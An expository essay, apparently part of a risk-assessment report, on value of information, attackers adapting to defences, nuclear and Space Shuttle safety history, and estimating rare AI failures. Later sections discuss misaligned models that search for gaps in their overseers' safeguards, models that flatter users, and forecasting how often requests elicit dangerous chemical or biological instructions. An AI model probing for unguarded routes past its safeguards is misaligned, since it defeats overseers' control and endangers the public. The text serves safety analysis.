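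Take the case where A's likelihood has a 90 per cent chance of being 0.001 and a 10 per cent chance of being 0.1. If she decides now, her best plan has an expected loss of 3.58. If she learns the true figure first, she can choose the right plan each time, and her expected loss is

0.9 × 1.62 + 0.1 × 7.59 ≈ 2.21

Perfect information is therefore worth about 1.37. If the study took one of her six units of effort, she would have five left for the failures themselves, but her expected loss would still fall to 2.82. The study would be worth doing if it took up to nearly two units, or almost a third of her effort.

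Real studies are sometimes wrong, so suppose that this one raises an alarm 80 per cent of the time when A's likelihood is 0.1, and 10 per cent of the time when it is 0.001. After an alarm, she still thinks the low figure is slightly more likely than not to be right, but she moves effort to A. The study is now worth 0.57, about two-fifths as much as perfect information. She should spend half a unit of effort on it, but not a whole one. The speaker in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives a rule of thumb that a test is not worth doing if it costs more than half the value of perfect information. He says he can't document the rule, but the rule is consistent with this example.

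Information has value only to someone who might change her plan because of it. The worst-case planner spends 4.21 units on A whatever he learns about its likelihood, so he should pay nothing for the study. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a similar result for policy choices, where a planner who maximises the worst-case outcome keeps the existing policy regardless of the data. This is a serious drawback if good evidence is cheap. A planner who uses maxmin with a range can still learn if the evidence lets her narrow the range.

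Manski points out that a planner who divides people between two treatments is also running an experiment, and can change the proportions as results come in. A company that fits one safeguard to three-quarters of its systems and another to the rest will learn which works better if the failure is common enough to show up, but may wait a long time if it is rare. If A's likelihood is per year, ten years without A lower the chance that the high figure is right only from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. If the high figure is right, there is a 65 per cent chance that A will happen during those ten years.

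## When the source of failure adapts to the defence

The three-failure example assumed that the company's effort did not change how likely each failure was. That is fair for a storm or a worn pump, but a thief can see what the company has protected and target something else. A likelihood that was right when the planner measured it may then become wrong because she acted on it. She could not have found this error in a longer record of past attacks, because it appears only once the defence is in place.

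### One measure and two routes

Suppose a company has recorded attacks on its systems for several years. Attackers took route 1 in 90 per cent of their attempts and route 2 in the rest, and half the attempts succeeded on either route. The company can afford one measure, which cuts the success rate on a route from 50 to 10 per cent. An estimator would put it on route 1, and would expect the overall success rate to fall to

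0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14

or 14 per cent. But route 2 is as open as ever. If all the attackers move there, they will succeed half the time, just as they did before the company spent anything.

The company could instead split the measure evenly between the two routes. If half the measure gives half the benefit, the success rate is 30 per cent on each, and attackers gain nothing by switching.

| Where the measure goes | Success if attackers keep to their old routes | Success if they all choose the weaker route |
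|---|---|---|
| All on route 1 | 14% | 50% |
| Split evenly | 30% | 30% |

Against attackers who switch routes, an even split is best because the two routes were equally easy to begin with. If route 2 had been harder, more of the measure should go to route 1. Golany and colleagues advise spreading money instead of concentrating it when an opponent chooses where to strike, to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. The worst-case planner in the three-failure example followed much the same rule, but he has a better reason for it here because an opponent is actually looking for the largest loss he has left open.

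Security specialists call this response "threat shifting". *Threat Shifting*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, applies the term to attackers who change their aims or targets to avoid or overcome safeguards they *perceive*. Hiding the measure might therefore keep attackers on route 1, but this helps only if they give up easily. An attacker who makes one attempt on each route gets in 55 per cent of the time if the whole measure is on route 1, and 51 per cent if the company has split it.

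### Security threat modelling

Engineers who protect computer systems usually start by asking what an attacker wants, what he can do and where he could get in. Microsoft's *The Trouble with Threat Modeling* (2007) notes that some people in the field use "what's your threat model" to mean "which attackers are you trying to stop?" The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, recommends that states protect nuclear material in a similar way, by describing their potential adversaries in detail in a *design basis threat* and designing physical protection to match.

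SAFECode's *Tactical Threat Modeling* (2017), a guide from a software industry group, sets out the usual procedure. A team draws the system, often as a diagram of how data move through it, and marks the points that an outsider could attack. The team lists the relevant threats, works out how each would unfold and what would stop it, and turns the answers into requirements for developers to build and testers to check. The best time to do this is after the team knows the system's main components but before it builds them, because design mistakes cost more to fix later. The team should revisit the threat model after changes such as adding a database or altering how users log in.

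According to SAFECode, some threat modelling methods end with a list of threats, while others also rate each threat's likelihood and consequences to help set priorities. Adam Shostack, whose job at Microsoft was once to improve threat modelling, explains why he prefers to end with the list in *Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. Responding to Wendy Nather's claim that no threat model is complete without probability, he agrees that probability matters but would consider it later. He says developers know what to do with a list of bugs and will rank them anyway before fixing them. If the security experts have already done their own ranking, he fears, they may not be in the room when the developers do theirs.

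The ratings are also unreliable. Security experts' risk estimates vary widely because they disagree about how difficult an attack would be (ben Othmane, Ranchal and colleagues, 2015). And a team still designing a system can hardly estimate how often attackers will use each route, because that depends partly on which routes the team defends. The team still needs to rank threats, but this suggests doing so after listing them, and again whenever the defences change.

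AI researchers sometimes use "threat modelling" in another sense. Ziosi and colleagues explain that in cybersecurity it means finding threats to a system, whereas in AI it can mean finding threats the system poses to others. Those threats include unplanned accidents.

### Brown and Cox on terrorism

A common formula for terrorism risk multiplies the chance of an attack by the chance that it succeeds and by the harm it would then do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the formula suits earthquakes and machine failures but not people who gather information before they act. (Cox is the same critic who found the faults in risk matrices.)

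An attacker who learns the results of an analysis can make them false. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defenders will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably would not work. He carries out the one in the middle, so the attacks that the experts thought most likely never happen. Another attacker, unsure of himself, might try whatever the experts think would work best. Their forecast then comes true, but it would have done so even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

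Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem, as another of their examples shows. An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting the death toll of each to 200,000. An analyst would expect the attacker to choose B, and so would prepare heavily for B alone.

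That is good advice if the attacker knows no more than she does. But suppose he can find out in advance whether B will work, though not whether A will. There is a 60 per cent chance that he learns B will work and goes ahead with it. Otherwise he tries A.

| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker cannot investigate | Expected deaths if he can investigate B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
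| Heavy, against B only | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Light, against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Against the better-informed attacker, defending only B saves 540,000 lives on average and splitting the defence saves 576,000. The analyst's estimates of 30 and 60 per cent were correct in both cases. She went wrong by predicting the attacker's choice as if he knew only what she knew.

Records of past attacks can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox illustrate this with an invented history in which some attackers are well trained and others are not.

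| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A, but type A has the better overall record because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who knows only the totals will conclude that type A is four times as likely to succeed, and will strengthen the defences against it. If the new defences drive everyone to type B, and each group keeps its success rate with that type, the share of attacks that succeed rises from 29 to 49 per cent. The example is extreme, and in practice nobody should trust a rate of 91 per cent based on eleven attacks. But it shows that even a large and accurate record may not reveal how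 often attackers will succeed once a defence makes them change their plans.

Brown and Cox recommend applying the maxmin rule to every set of attack probabilities that fits what the defender knows. They also recommend spending more on *resilience*, the ability to keep working through an attack or recover quickly from it. For example, they would worry less about whether terrorists will attack a particular electricity substation than about whether losing it would cause a blackout.

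Their advice could change the security chief's choice between two projects in the weight-theft example. Preventing break-ins would remove 60 per cent of the risk, and limiting the harm after a theft would remove 50 per cent. But thieves who can no longer break in may bribe an employee instead. If bribery replaces more than a sixth of the prevented break-ins, limiting the harm becomes the better choice, because it works however the thief got in.

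### The dispute over the bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had already used the approach that Brown and Cox criticise. In 2006 it finished an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. Experts estimated the probability of each choice terrorists would have to make, such as which target to attack and which agent to acquire, and DHS combined their estimates in an event tree.

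DHS asked the National Research Council to review its assessment. The resulting report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical mistakes and needless complexity, but its most basic objection was that DHS had treated terrorists' decisions as random events. For a problem this complex, the Council wrote, the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". That means analysts should start with what terrorists want and what they can see of the country's defences, and work out which attack would suit them best. The reviewers proposed three kinds of model for this. In one, the government invests in defences that the attacker can see, the attacker responds, and the government deals with the attack using whatever it has bought. The reviewers said nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected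 it.

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five of the reviewers illustrate the case by imagining experts applying the method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as a target and airliners as a weapon, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker than the one about choice, because any attack is improbable when described in that much detail, and an event tree is meant to add up the probabilities of many such attacks, as with the hundred failures at one in a thousand. Brown was one of the five, so the review and his later paper with Cox are not independent.

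DHS (2008) rejected much of the criticism after seeing a draft. It said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had considered terrorists' aims and ways of deciding, and had real though incomplete information about them. It also objected that two of the proposed models amounted to "worst-case based planning", because they assumed that terrorists always know which choices will do the most harm. DHS argued that a biological attack involves many complicated steps, and that even the government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict the result. It thought a realistic model would use the consequences that terrorists *expect*.

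The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) also criticised worst-case work, observing that assessments had traditionally concentrated on improbable disasters and paid little attention to what was known about actual adversaries. Brown and Cox replied that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things that the analysts do not.

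DHS was right that an all-knowing attacker is as unrealistic as a random one. But DHS proposed a model based on what terrorists expect, which would also derive their choice instead of taking it as given, so the two sides disagreed less on that point than it seemed. Both approaches would need good intelligence about what attackers believe and can do.

### What past attacks still reveal

Attackers have limited money, skills and time, and they tend to repeat what has worked. A gang that is good at writing fraudulent emails may not know how to get through a locked door. In the two-route example, the company does better by putting the whole measure on route 1 unless more than four in nine of the attackers there switch to route 2. It only has to predict whether roughly half of them would switch.

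Incident records can help answer that question, especially if they show how attackers responded to earlier defences. If attackers took two years to change their methods last time, a measure that works for two years may be worth buying. A quiet period is harder to interpret. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who strikes only when his chance of success is high enough, so a year without attacks may mean that nobody is interested or that a patient attacker is waiting.

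AI may weaken the influence of habit on attackers. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of criminals who use AI to collect email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages, each of which then takes less skill and time. If learning a new method becomes easy, more attackers will switch, and records of their old habits will go out of date sooner.

### Which AI failures adapt

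When a developer blocks one way of getting dangerous help from a model, some users give up and others look for another way, so the number of attempts before the block is a poor guide to what will happen after it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accounts for this by requiring developers who follow it to leave a safety margin that covers, among other things, the chance that someone gets round a safeguard or switches it off. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave no such margin.

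Ordinary malfunctions do not adapt. A chatbot that invents a legal citation is not trying to deceive anyone, and it will not invent subtler ones when a law firm starts checking. If the checkers caught 90 per cent of the false citations in a fair sample last month, they should catch about 90 per cent this month, as long as the model, the questions and the checking stay the same. The firm's lawyers may change, though, by reading less carefully once they know that somebody else is checking. That is a reason to keep measuring, but not to treat the chatbot as an opponent.

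Misalignment is harder to classify, because a misaligned model and the process that created it behave differently. In the terms of *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the model may be optimising against its overseers, but the training process is not. A dangerous model that training could have produced, but did not, never gets the chance to do anything, so what matters at that stage is how common such models are. The risk therefore has two parts:

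chance of harm = chance that training produces a misaligned model × chance that such a model gets past the safeguards

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that training produces a misaligned model, and that its overseers have closed nine of the ten ways it could do harm. If the model picked one of the ten at random, the risk of harm would be 0.5 per cent. If it searches for the open one and finds it, the risk is 5 per cent, and closing the other nine has not reduced it. If the developer instead changes the training so that misaligned models are a tenth as likely, the risk falls to 0.5 per cent even if such a model would find every gap.

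A planner can therefore assume the worst about what a misaligned model would do and still estimate how often training produces one, if she has evidence for the estimate. Some researchers plan their safeguards as if a model might be working against them, but that assumption does not suit every kind of misalignment. A model that has merely learned to flatter its users has a goal its developers did not want, but if it is not looking for gaps in their safeguards, they can count its failures as they would count invented citations.

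## What nuclear power and the Space Shuttle show about each approach

Nuclear regulators and NASA both relied mainly on assumed failures at first, and both made more use of probability estimates after serious accidents. Their records show which dangers engineers found with each approach and which they missed.

### Accidents that reactor designers had to assume

The first commercial reactors had no accident record, so regulators named a set of accidents, called *design-basis accidents*, and required designers to show that a plant could survive each one. The best known is a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the reactor shuts down, so the core melts unless emergency pumps replace the lost water. The designer has to show that the pumps will replace it, but does not have to estimate how often such a pipe breaks.

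Under the *single-failure criterion*, she must also assume that any one component of the emergency system fails at the same time. Since a pump might not start, she installs a second. She doesn't have to plan for both pumps failing, or for an operator switching both off.

Officials also had a worst-case figure for the harm. In 1957 researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory considered a sudden loss of coolant in which the emergency cooling and the containment building both failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, they found that such an accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts, who put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but it admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. Congress wanted an upper limit on the harm so that it could arrange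 adequate compensation for the public. A worst case suits that purpose, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which part of a plant to improve.

### Small leaks and large ones

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission asked a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a realistic estimate instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the team's *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, in 1975. About sixty people spent three years applying event trees and fault trees to two American plants. They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. With a hundred reactors, the chance of a core melting would be about one in 200 each year.

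For one of the two plants, the team compared breaks of different sizes. The last column shows the team's figures for melts divided by its figures for breaks.

| Width of the break | Breaks per reactor-year | Core melts per reactor-year | Share of breaks that end in a melt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in a million | 3% |
| 2 to 6 inches | 3 in 10,000 | 6 in a million | 2% |
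| ½ to 2 inches | 10 in 10,000 | 20 in a million | 2% |

The smallest breaks cause almost seven times as many meltdowns as the largest, because they are ten times as common and the emergency cooling is hardly more likely to work. After a small leak, the pressure in the reactor stays too high for the low-pressure pumps that handle large breaks to force water in, so the plant depends on separate high-pressure pumps. Even a perfect low-pressure system would not make small leaks any safer, so a plant that can survive the worst accident may not survive a lesser one.

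Operator error also contributed to the risk. Once the first supply of emergency water runs out, an operator has to realign the system so that cooling can continue. The team attributed most of the estimated chance of failure at that stage to the operator making a mistake.

Another weakness was a pair of valves, one behind the other, that kept high-pressure water out of pipes too weak to hold it. If both failed, the pipes would burst and radioactivity could escape without passing through the containment building. An engineer who assumes one failure at a time would see nothing wrong, since either valve alone can hold back the water. But the plant's tests could not reveal that one valve had already failed. The team estimated the frequency of this accident at only 4 in a million reactor-years, yet it was the most likely cause of a very large release. Testing each valve every month would have cost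 very little and made the accident about twenty times rarer.

### The Lewis review

The study's summary concluded that fires, explosions, storms and similar events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. Critics attacked the calculations, and the regulator appointed a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to examine them.

Rasmussen's team had claimed to know accident probabilities to within about a factor of five either way. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found that these error ranges were "greatly understated". They blamed scarce data, faulty statistics and the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems. They could not say whether the team's estimate of the chance of a core melt was too high or too low, because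 the errors ran in both directions. For example, the team might have missed some common-cause failures, which would make the estimate too low, but it had also given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which would make it too high.

Operators had done that in 1975, when a cable fire damaged the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Rasmussen's team had judged that large fires mattered little. After Browns Ferry, they calculated that such fires would add about a fifth to the chance of a meltdown, which they considered within their margin of error. The reviewers remained unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added so little to the risk.

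The reviewers nevertheless called the method sound and wanted the regulator to use it more. Where data were poor, analysts could still draw the trees to learn how accidents develop, without being pressed to supply a number. The reviewers also complained that the regulator had ignored the study's most useful result, its ranking of dangers, which could be right even if its estimate of total risk was badly wrong. WASH-1400 had ranked small leaks and human error among the main dangers, but the regulator had not given them matching attention in its research programme or its rules.

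Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed that the error ranges were too narrow, but argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of twelve.

### Three Mile Island

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the panel's findings and disowned the study's summary. The commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, writes in *The Reactor Safety Study* that probabilistic risk assessment was then dead "for two months". On 28 March a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape, as a small leak would. The control room's instruments did not make this clear, and the operators thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted.

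After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the industry and its regulator had been preoccupied with large pipe breaks and had assumed that a plant able to survive those could cope with anything smaller. Lewis and his colleagues had complained about the neglect of small leaks six months before the accident. Wellock reports that the inquiries after the accident called for more risk assessment, and that by 1982 the regulator's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs and deciding what to inspect.

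WASH-1400 had identified the right kind of accident, but not this route to it. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) points out that WASH-1400 had not allowed for control rooms that left operators unable to diagnose the fault. The older approach of assuming the worst accident did help, because engineers had built the containment to withstand the break of a large pipe, and this last barrier kept nearly all the radioactivity inside. But they had neglected likelier accidents that could also make the containment necessary.

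In 1995 the regulator adopted a policy of using risk assessment in all its work, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement the assumed accidents and layered defences. Risk assessment can show that a rule is missing or that an existing rule achieves little. The regulator still requires plants to withstand the assumed accidents, in case the analysts have left something out.

### Fukushima

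On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant from Japan's electricity grid. Its emergency generators started, but a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of them or the switchboards that carried their power, and three reactor cores melted.

WASH-1400 had treated waves and power failures separately. It noted that coastal plants had to withstand the largest waves their designers could expect, and judged the remaining risk negligible. For a loss of power at one of its two plants, the team multiplied the yearly chance of losing the grid, the chance that the backup cooling would then fail, and the chance that nobody would restore the grid within about an hour:

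0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006

That is 6 per million reactor-years. But a disaster that knocks out the grid, floods the generators and keeps repair crews away raises all three figures at once.

The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed it for a wave of 3.1 metres and raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. Engineers calculated these heights from assumed earthquakes, based on known ones, and did not estimate how likely a higher wave was. Also in 2002, a Japanese government panel estimated that there was about a 20 per cent chance of a large tsunami-producing earthquake somewhere along the offshore trench within thirty years. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers considered the panel's view unproven and asked an engineering society to study it. They had built no higher defences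 by the time the tsunami came.

TEPCO had therefore assumed too small a wave and then failed to act on an estimate that pointed to a larger one. It would have done better to assume a later step in the accident, the loss of all electric power. If regulators had required the company to plan for days without power, whatever the cause, nobody would have needed to settle how high a wave could be. TEPCO would probably have kept portable generators and pumps on high ground and trained its staff to connect them quickly. Japan's guidelines instead allowed designers to ignore a long loss of power, because crews were expected to restore the grid or the generators soon.

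Even this assumption protects a plant only if the assumed failure is severe enough. A similar rule had applied to American plants since 1988, but it required most of them to cope without power for only four to eight hours, and Fukushima was without power for more than a week. The flood also disabled some of the batteries, so a plan that relied on batteries would have failed at the reactors that lost them.

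Benjamin and colleagues count Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000. That is four times the 1975 estimate of one in 20,000. Counting each melted reactor at Fukushima separately raises the rate to one in 3,000. If the 1975 estimate had been right, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would have been about 4 per cent, so it was probably too low. The test is not entirely fair, since Rasmussen's team studied two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. But the record gives little support to the claim that the team overstated the risk twelvefold.

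### The Shuttle's list of critical items

NASA had largely given up numerical risk estimates during the Apollo programme, after one estimate put the chance of success below 5 per cent. For the Space Shuttle, engineers used failure mode and effects analysis and classed each failure by its worst possible effect. A part whose failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle was *Criticality 1*, or 1R if it had a backup. NASA's policy forbade flying with such parts, but nobody could build a Shuttle without them, so engineers wrote a justification for keeping each one and managers granted a waiver.

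In January 1986 hot gas leaked through a joint in one of the Shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets and ruptured the Shuttle's fuel tank, killing all seven astronauts. At the time, there were 2,369 items in the two most critical classes. By November 1987 NASA counted 4,686, according to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988). The number rose because engineers had re-examined the whole vehicle under new rules, which made them count individual components and include pressure vessels, and not because the Shuttle had become twice as dangerous. In the main engine's pumps and turbines alone, the number of items rose from 8 to 67.

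NASA managers told the Council's committee that every item on the list was equally catastrophic and so deserved equal attention. The committee replied that equal attention could harm safety, because it left senior managers less time for the most likely failures. Before the *Challenger* accident, 56 Criticality 1 failures had occurred on the orbiter in flight without producing the worst effect. The committee compared this with nuclear power, where a risk assessment might find several million sequences leading to a core melt, but five to ten of them account for 90 per cent of the risk.

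Classing failures by their worst effect correctly put the booster on the list, but it also put more than two thousand other parts there. In the justification from December 1982, engineers cited successful tests and flights but left out the damage to a joint's rubber seal on the Shuttle's second flight. Nobody added the damage seen on later flights or NASA's data suggesting that temperature affected the seals. When managers have to waive a rule against all Criticality 1 items thousands of times, safety depends on how carefully they judge each waiver, even if the rule sounds stricter than any estimate of likelihood. The committee found no consistent criteria for those judgements.

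Like the single-failure criterion, NASA's analyses concentrated on one failure at a time. The National Research Council criticised them for neglecting combinations of failures across different parts of the vehicle. In both fatal Shuttle accidents, a problem in one part damaged another. Gas from *Challenger*'s booster reached the fuel tank, and in 2003 foam from *Columbia*'s fuel tank punctured the wing.

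NASA accepted much of this advice. In the National Research Council's *Letter Reports to the Administrator of NASA and NASA Response*, NASA described plans to rank the critical items partly by likelihood and to try probabilistic risk assessment on two Shuttle systems. The committee worried that the ranking would take place during preparations for the next flight but not influence them.

### From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10

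The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated *Challenger*, asked NASA's staff how likely a flight was to end in disaster. His appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, records estimates ranging from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

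Estimates for the main engines varied as much. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Managers again said 1 in 100,000. Feynman preferred to look at flight records, which showed that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights by solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought careful selection and inspection might bring this below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials had argued that such figures did not apply, because the chance of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

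NASA later recalculated the early risks using what it had learned from thirty years of flights. Benjamin and colleagues report a recalculated risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. collectSPACE, a space news site, reported slightly higher figures from an internal NASA study, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. Hindsight may have made these estimates too high. NASA completed its first 24 flights without a loss, which had only about a 7 per cent chance of happening if the internal study's figures are right. It lost two Shuttles in 135 flights altogether, or about 1 in 68.

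Benjamin and colleagues calculate that a proper risk assessment before *Challenger* would also have understated the risk, by about fivefold, because analysts did not yet appreciate the dangers from the boosters and the foam. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the assessment would have put it at about 1 in 50, which is still 2,000 times the managers' figure and might have made them ask why they were so confident. The result would have depended on the analyst, though. The estimate was 1 in 35 in one early study and between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 in another.

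### What carries over to AI

A severe accident can show that a risk estimate was far too low without showing what the right one is. By the managers' estimate, the chance of losing a Shuttle in the first 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000, so the loss of *Challenger* was strong evidence that they were wrong. But the chance that the first loss would come on the 25th flight is about 0.8 per cent whether the risk per flight is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. Similarly, an AI company that had suffered one catastrophe would know that its safety argument was poor, but it might still be unable to estimate within a factor of ten how often to expect another.

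Near misses are more common than accidents. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as a similar one later did at Three Mile Island. Operators made much the same mistake at both plants, but the core at Davis-Besse was not damaged. The Shuttle's seals also eroded on several flights before *Challenger*. Such warnings help only if people interpret them correctly. On one flight, a seal eroded a third as far as it could before failing, and officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all. If a model got through two safeguards and a third stopped it, an AI developer could make the same mistake by recording the event as proof that layered defences work.

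Design changes are a bigger problem for AI than they were for reactors. Rasmussen's team advised against applying their results beyond the first hundred reactors or about five years, because they expected newer plants to be safer. But a design change can also increase risk. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank, more debris struck the orbiter and the estimated risk of losing a crew rose by about 80 per cent. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) estimates that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights and then dropped in steps, mainly after the two accidents had shown engineers what to fix.

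Benjamin and colleagues found that uncrewed rockets also became safer as engineers removed the causes of past failures, with the chance of losing a rocket halving about every forty flights. They compared each rocket's early failure rate with the rate that known risks alone would produce. The early rate was about ten times as high for the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers developed in a great hurry, three times as high for the American Atlas, and almost the same for Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket. An AI developer could use such ratios to set a safety margin, multiplying its estimate of the known risks by a larger number for a new kind of system than for a small change to an old one. The rocket figures are no guide to the right multiplier for AI, and a developer that replaces its models every few months may never get the equivalent of forty flights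 with one design.

No attacker caused the accidents discussed here, so analysts could rank them without considering how an attacker would respond to the defences. Nuclear plants were also possible targets for sabotage, but Rasmussen's team left out most of that risk because they found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would try. They argued instead that sabotage could do no more harm than the worst accident they had already considered, and that guards and barriers would make it difficult. An AI company can't assume that stolen weights would do no more harm than its worst accident, because a thief who removes the model's safeguards may do more.

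## Whether the likelihood of severe AI failures can be estimated

Failures should be much easier to count in AI models than in the Space Shuttle, which NASA flew 135 times in thirty years. An AI developer can send a model millions of requests before releasing it, and can repeat one request thousands of times to see how the answers vary. But users send popular models billions of requests a day, so a failure too rare for testers to see can still happen daily.

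### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. If the tests are independent, the chance that *n* of them pass without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. A tester with a clean record can ask how large *p* could be before such a record became surprising. If she counts anything with less than a 5 per cent chance as surprising, the limit is

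e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This limit is a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. A thousand clean tests show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, and a tester needs about three million to show that it is below one in a million. If she sees a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and she needs 4.7 million tests to reach the same conclusion.

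Even a failure rate of one in a million is high for a popular model, because a billion uses would produce 1,000 failures. A developer could tolerate 1,000 rude replies, but not 1,000 sets of working instructions for a nerve agent. To show that a billion uses would produce fewer than one failure on average, testers would need to run three billion tests without a failure.

The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that somebody recognises every failure. If the program that grades the answers misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If the model fails only on a kind of request that the tests don't include, it can pass any number of them.

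Developers also employ *red teams*, who search for failures instead of testing at random. Red teams find failures sooner, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability. A red team that breaks a model after a month of clever work learns that the failure is possible, but learns very little about how many users will encounter it.

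### Forecasting from requests that nearly failed

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce thousands of refusals and one dangerous answer. An ordinary test marks a single answer as a pass or a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the chance that each request would produce the dangerous answer, which they call its *elicitation probability*. They could usually calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the dangerous answer to appear. Requests that passed the test could therefore still be evidence of risk, as the worn seals were on Shuttle flights that landed safely.

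Most of the danger comes from the few requests most likely to elicit a failure, and a larger number of users will send more extreme requests. Jones and colleagues found that if *p* is the probability that the worst of *n* requests elicits a failure, then −log *p* shrinks roughly as a power of *n*.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of getting a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will get a dangerous answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who tested 1,000 requests and saw no failure would still have good reason to expect one after release.

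The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements, because Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to only the ten highest values in the test. If the exponent for 1,000 requests had been 4.5 instead of 4, the forecast for 100,000 requests would have been one in 340 instead of one in 60.

To check the method, they gave several Claude models generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the true worst case. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were that accurate.

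The method's estimates were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. It underestimated the chance in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the most dangerous ones. Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller test on one model, which counted any answer containing a telling keyword, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

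These forecasts extrapolated at most a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion uses would require extrapolating a millionfold. Jones and colleagues also assumed that users' requests would come from the same source as the test requests. Real attackers change their wording when a request fails, so they may find worse requests than the pattern predicts.

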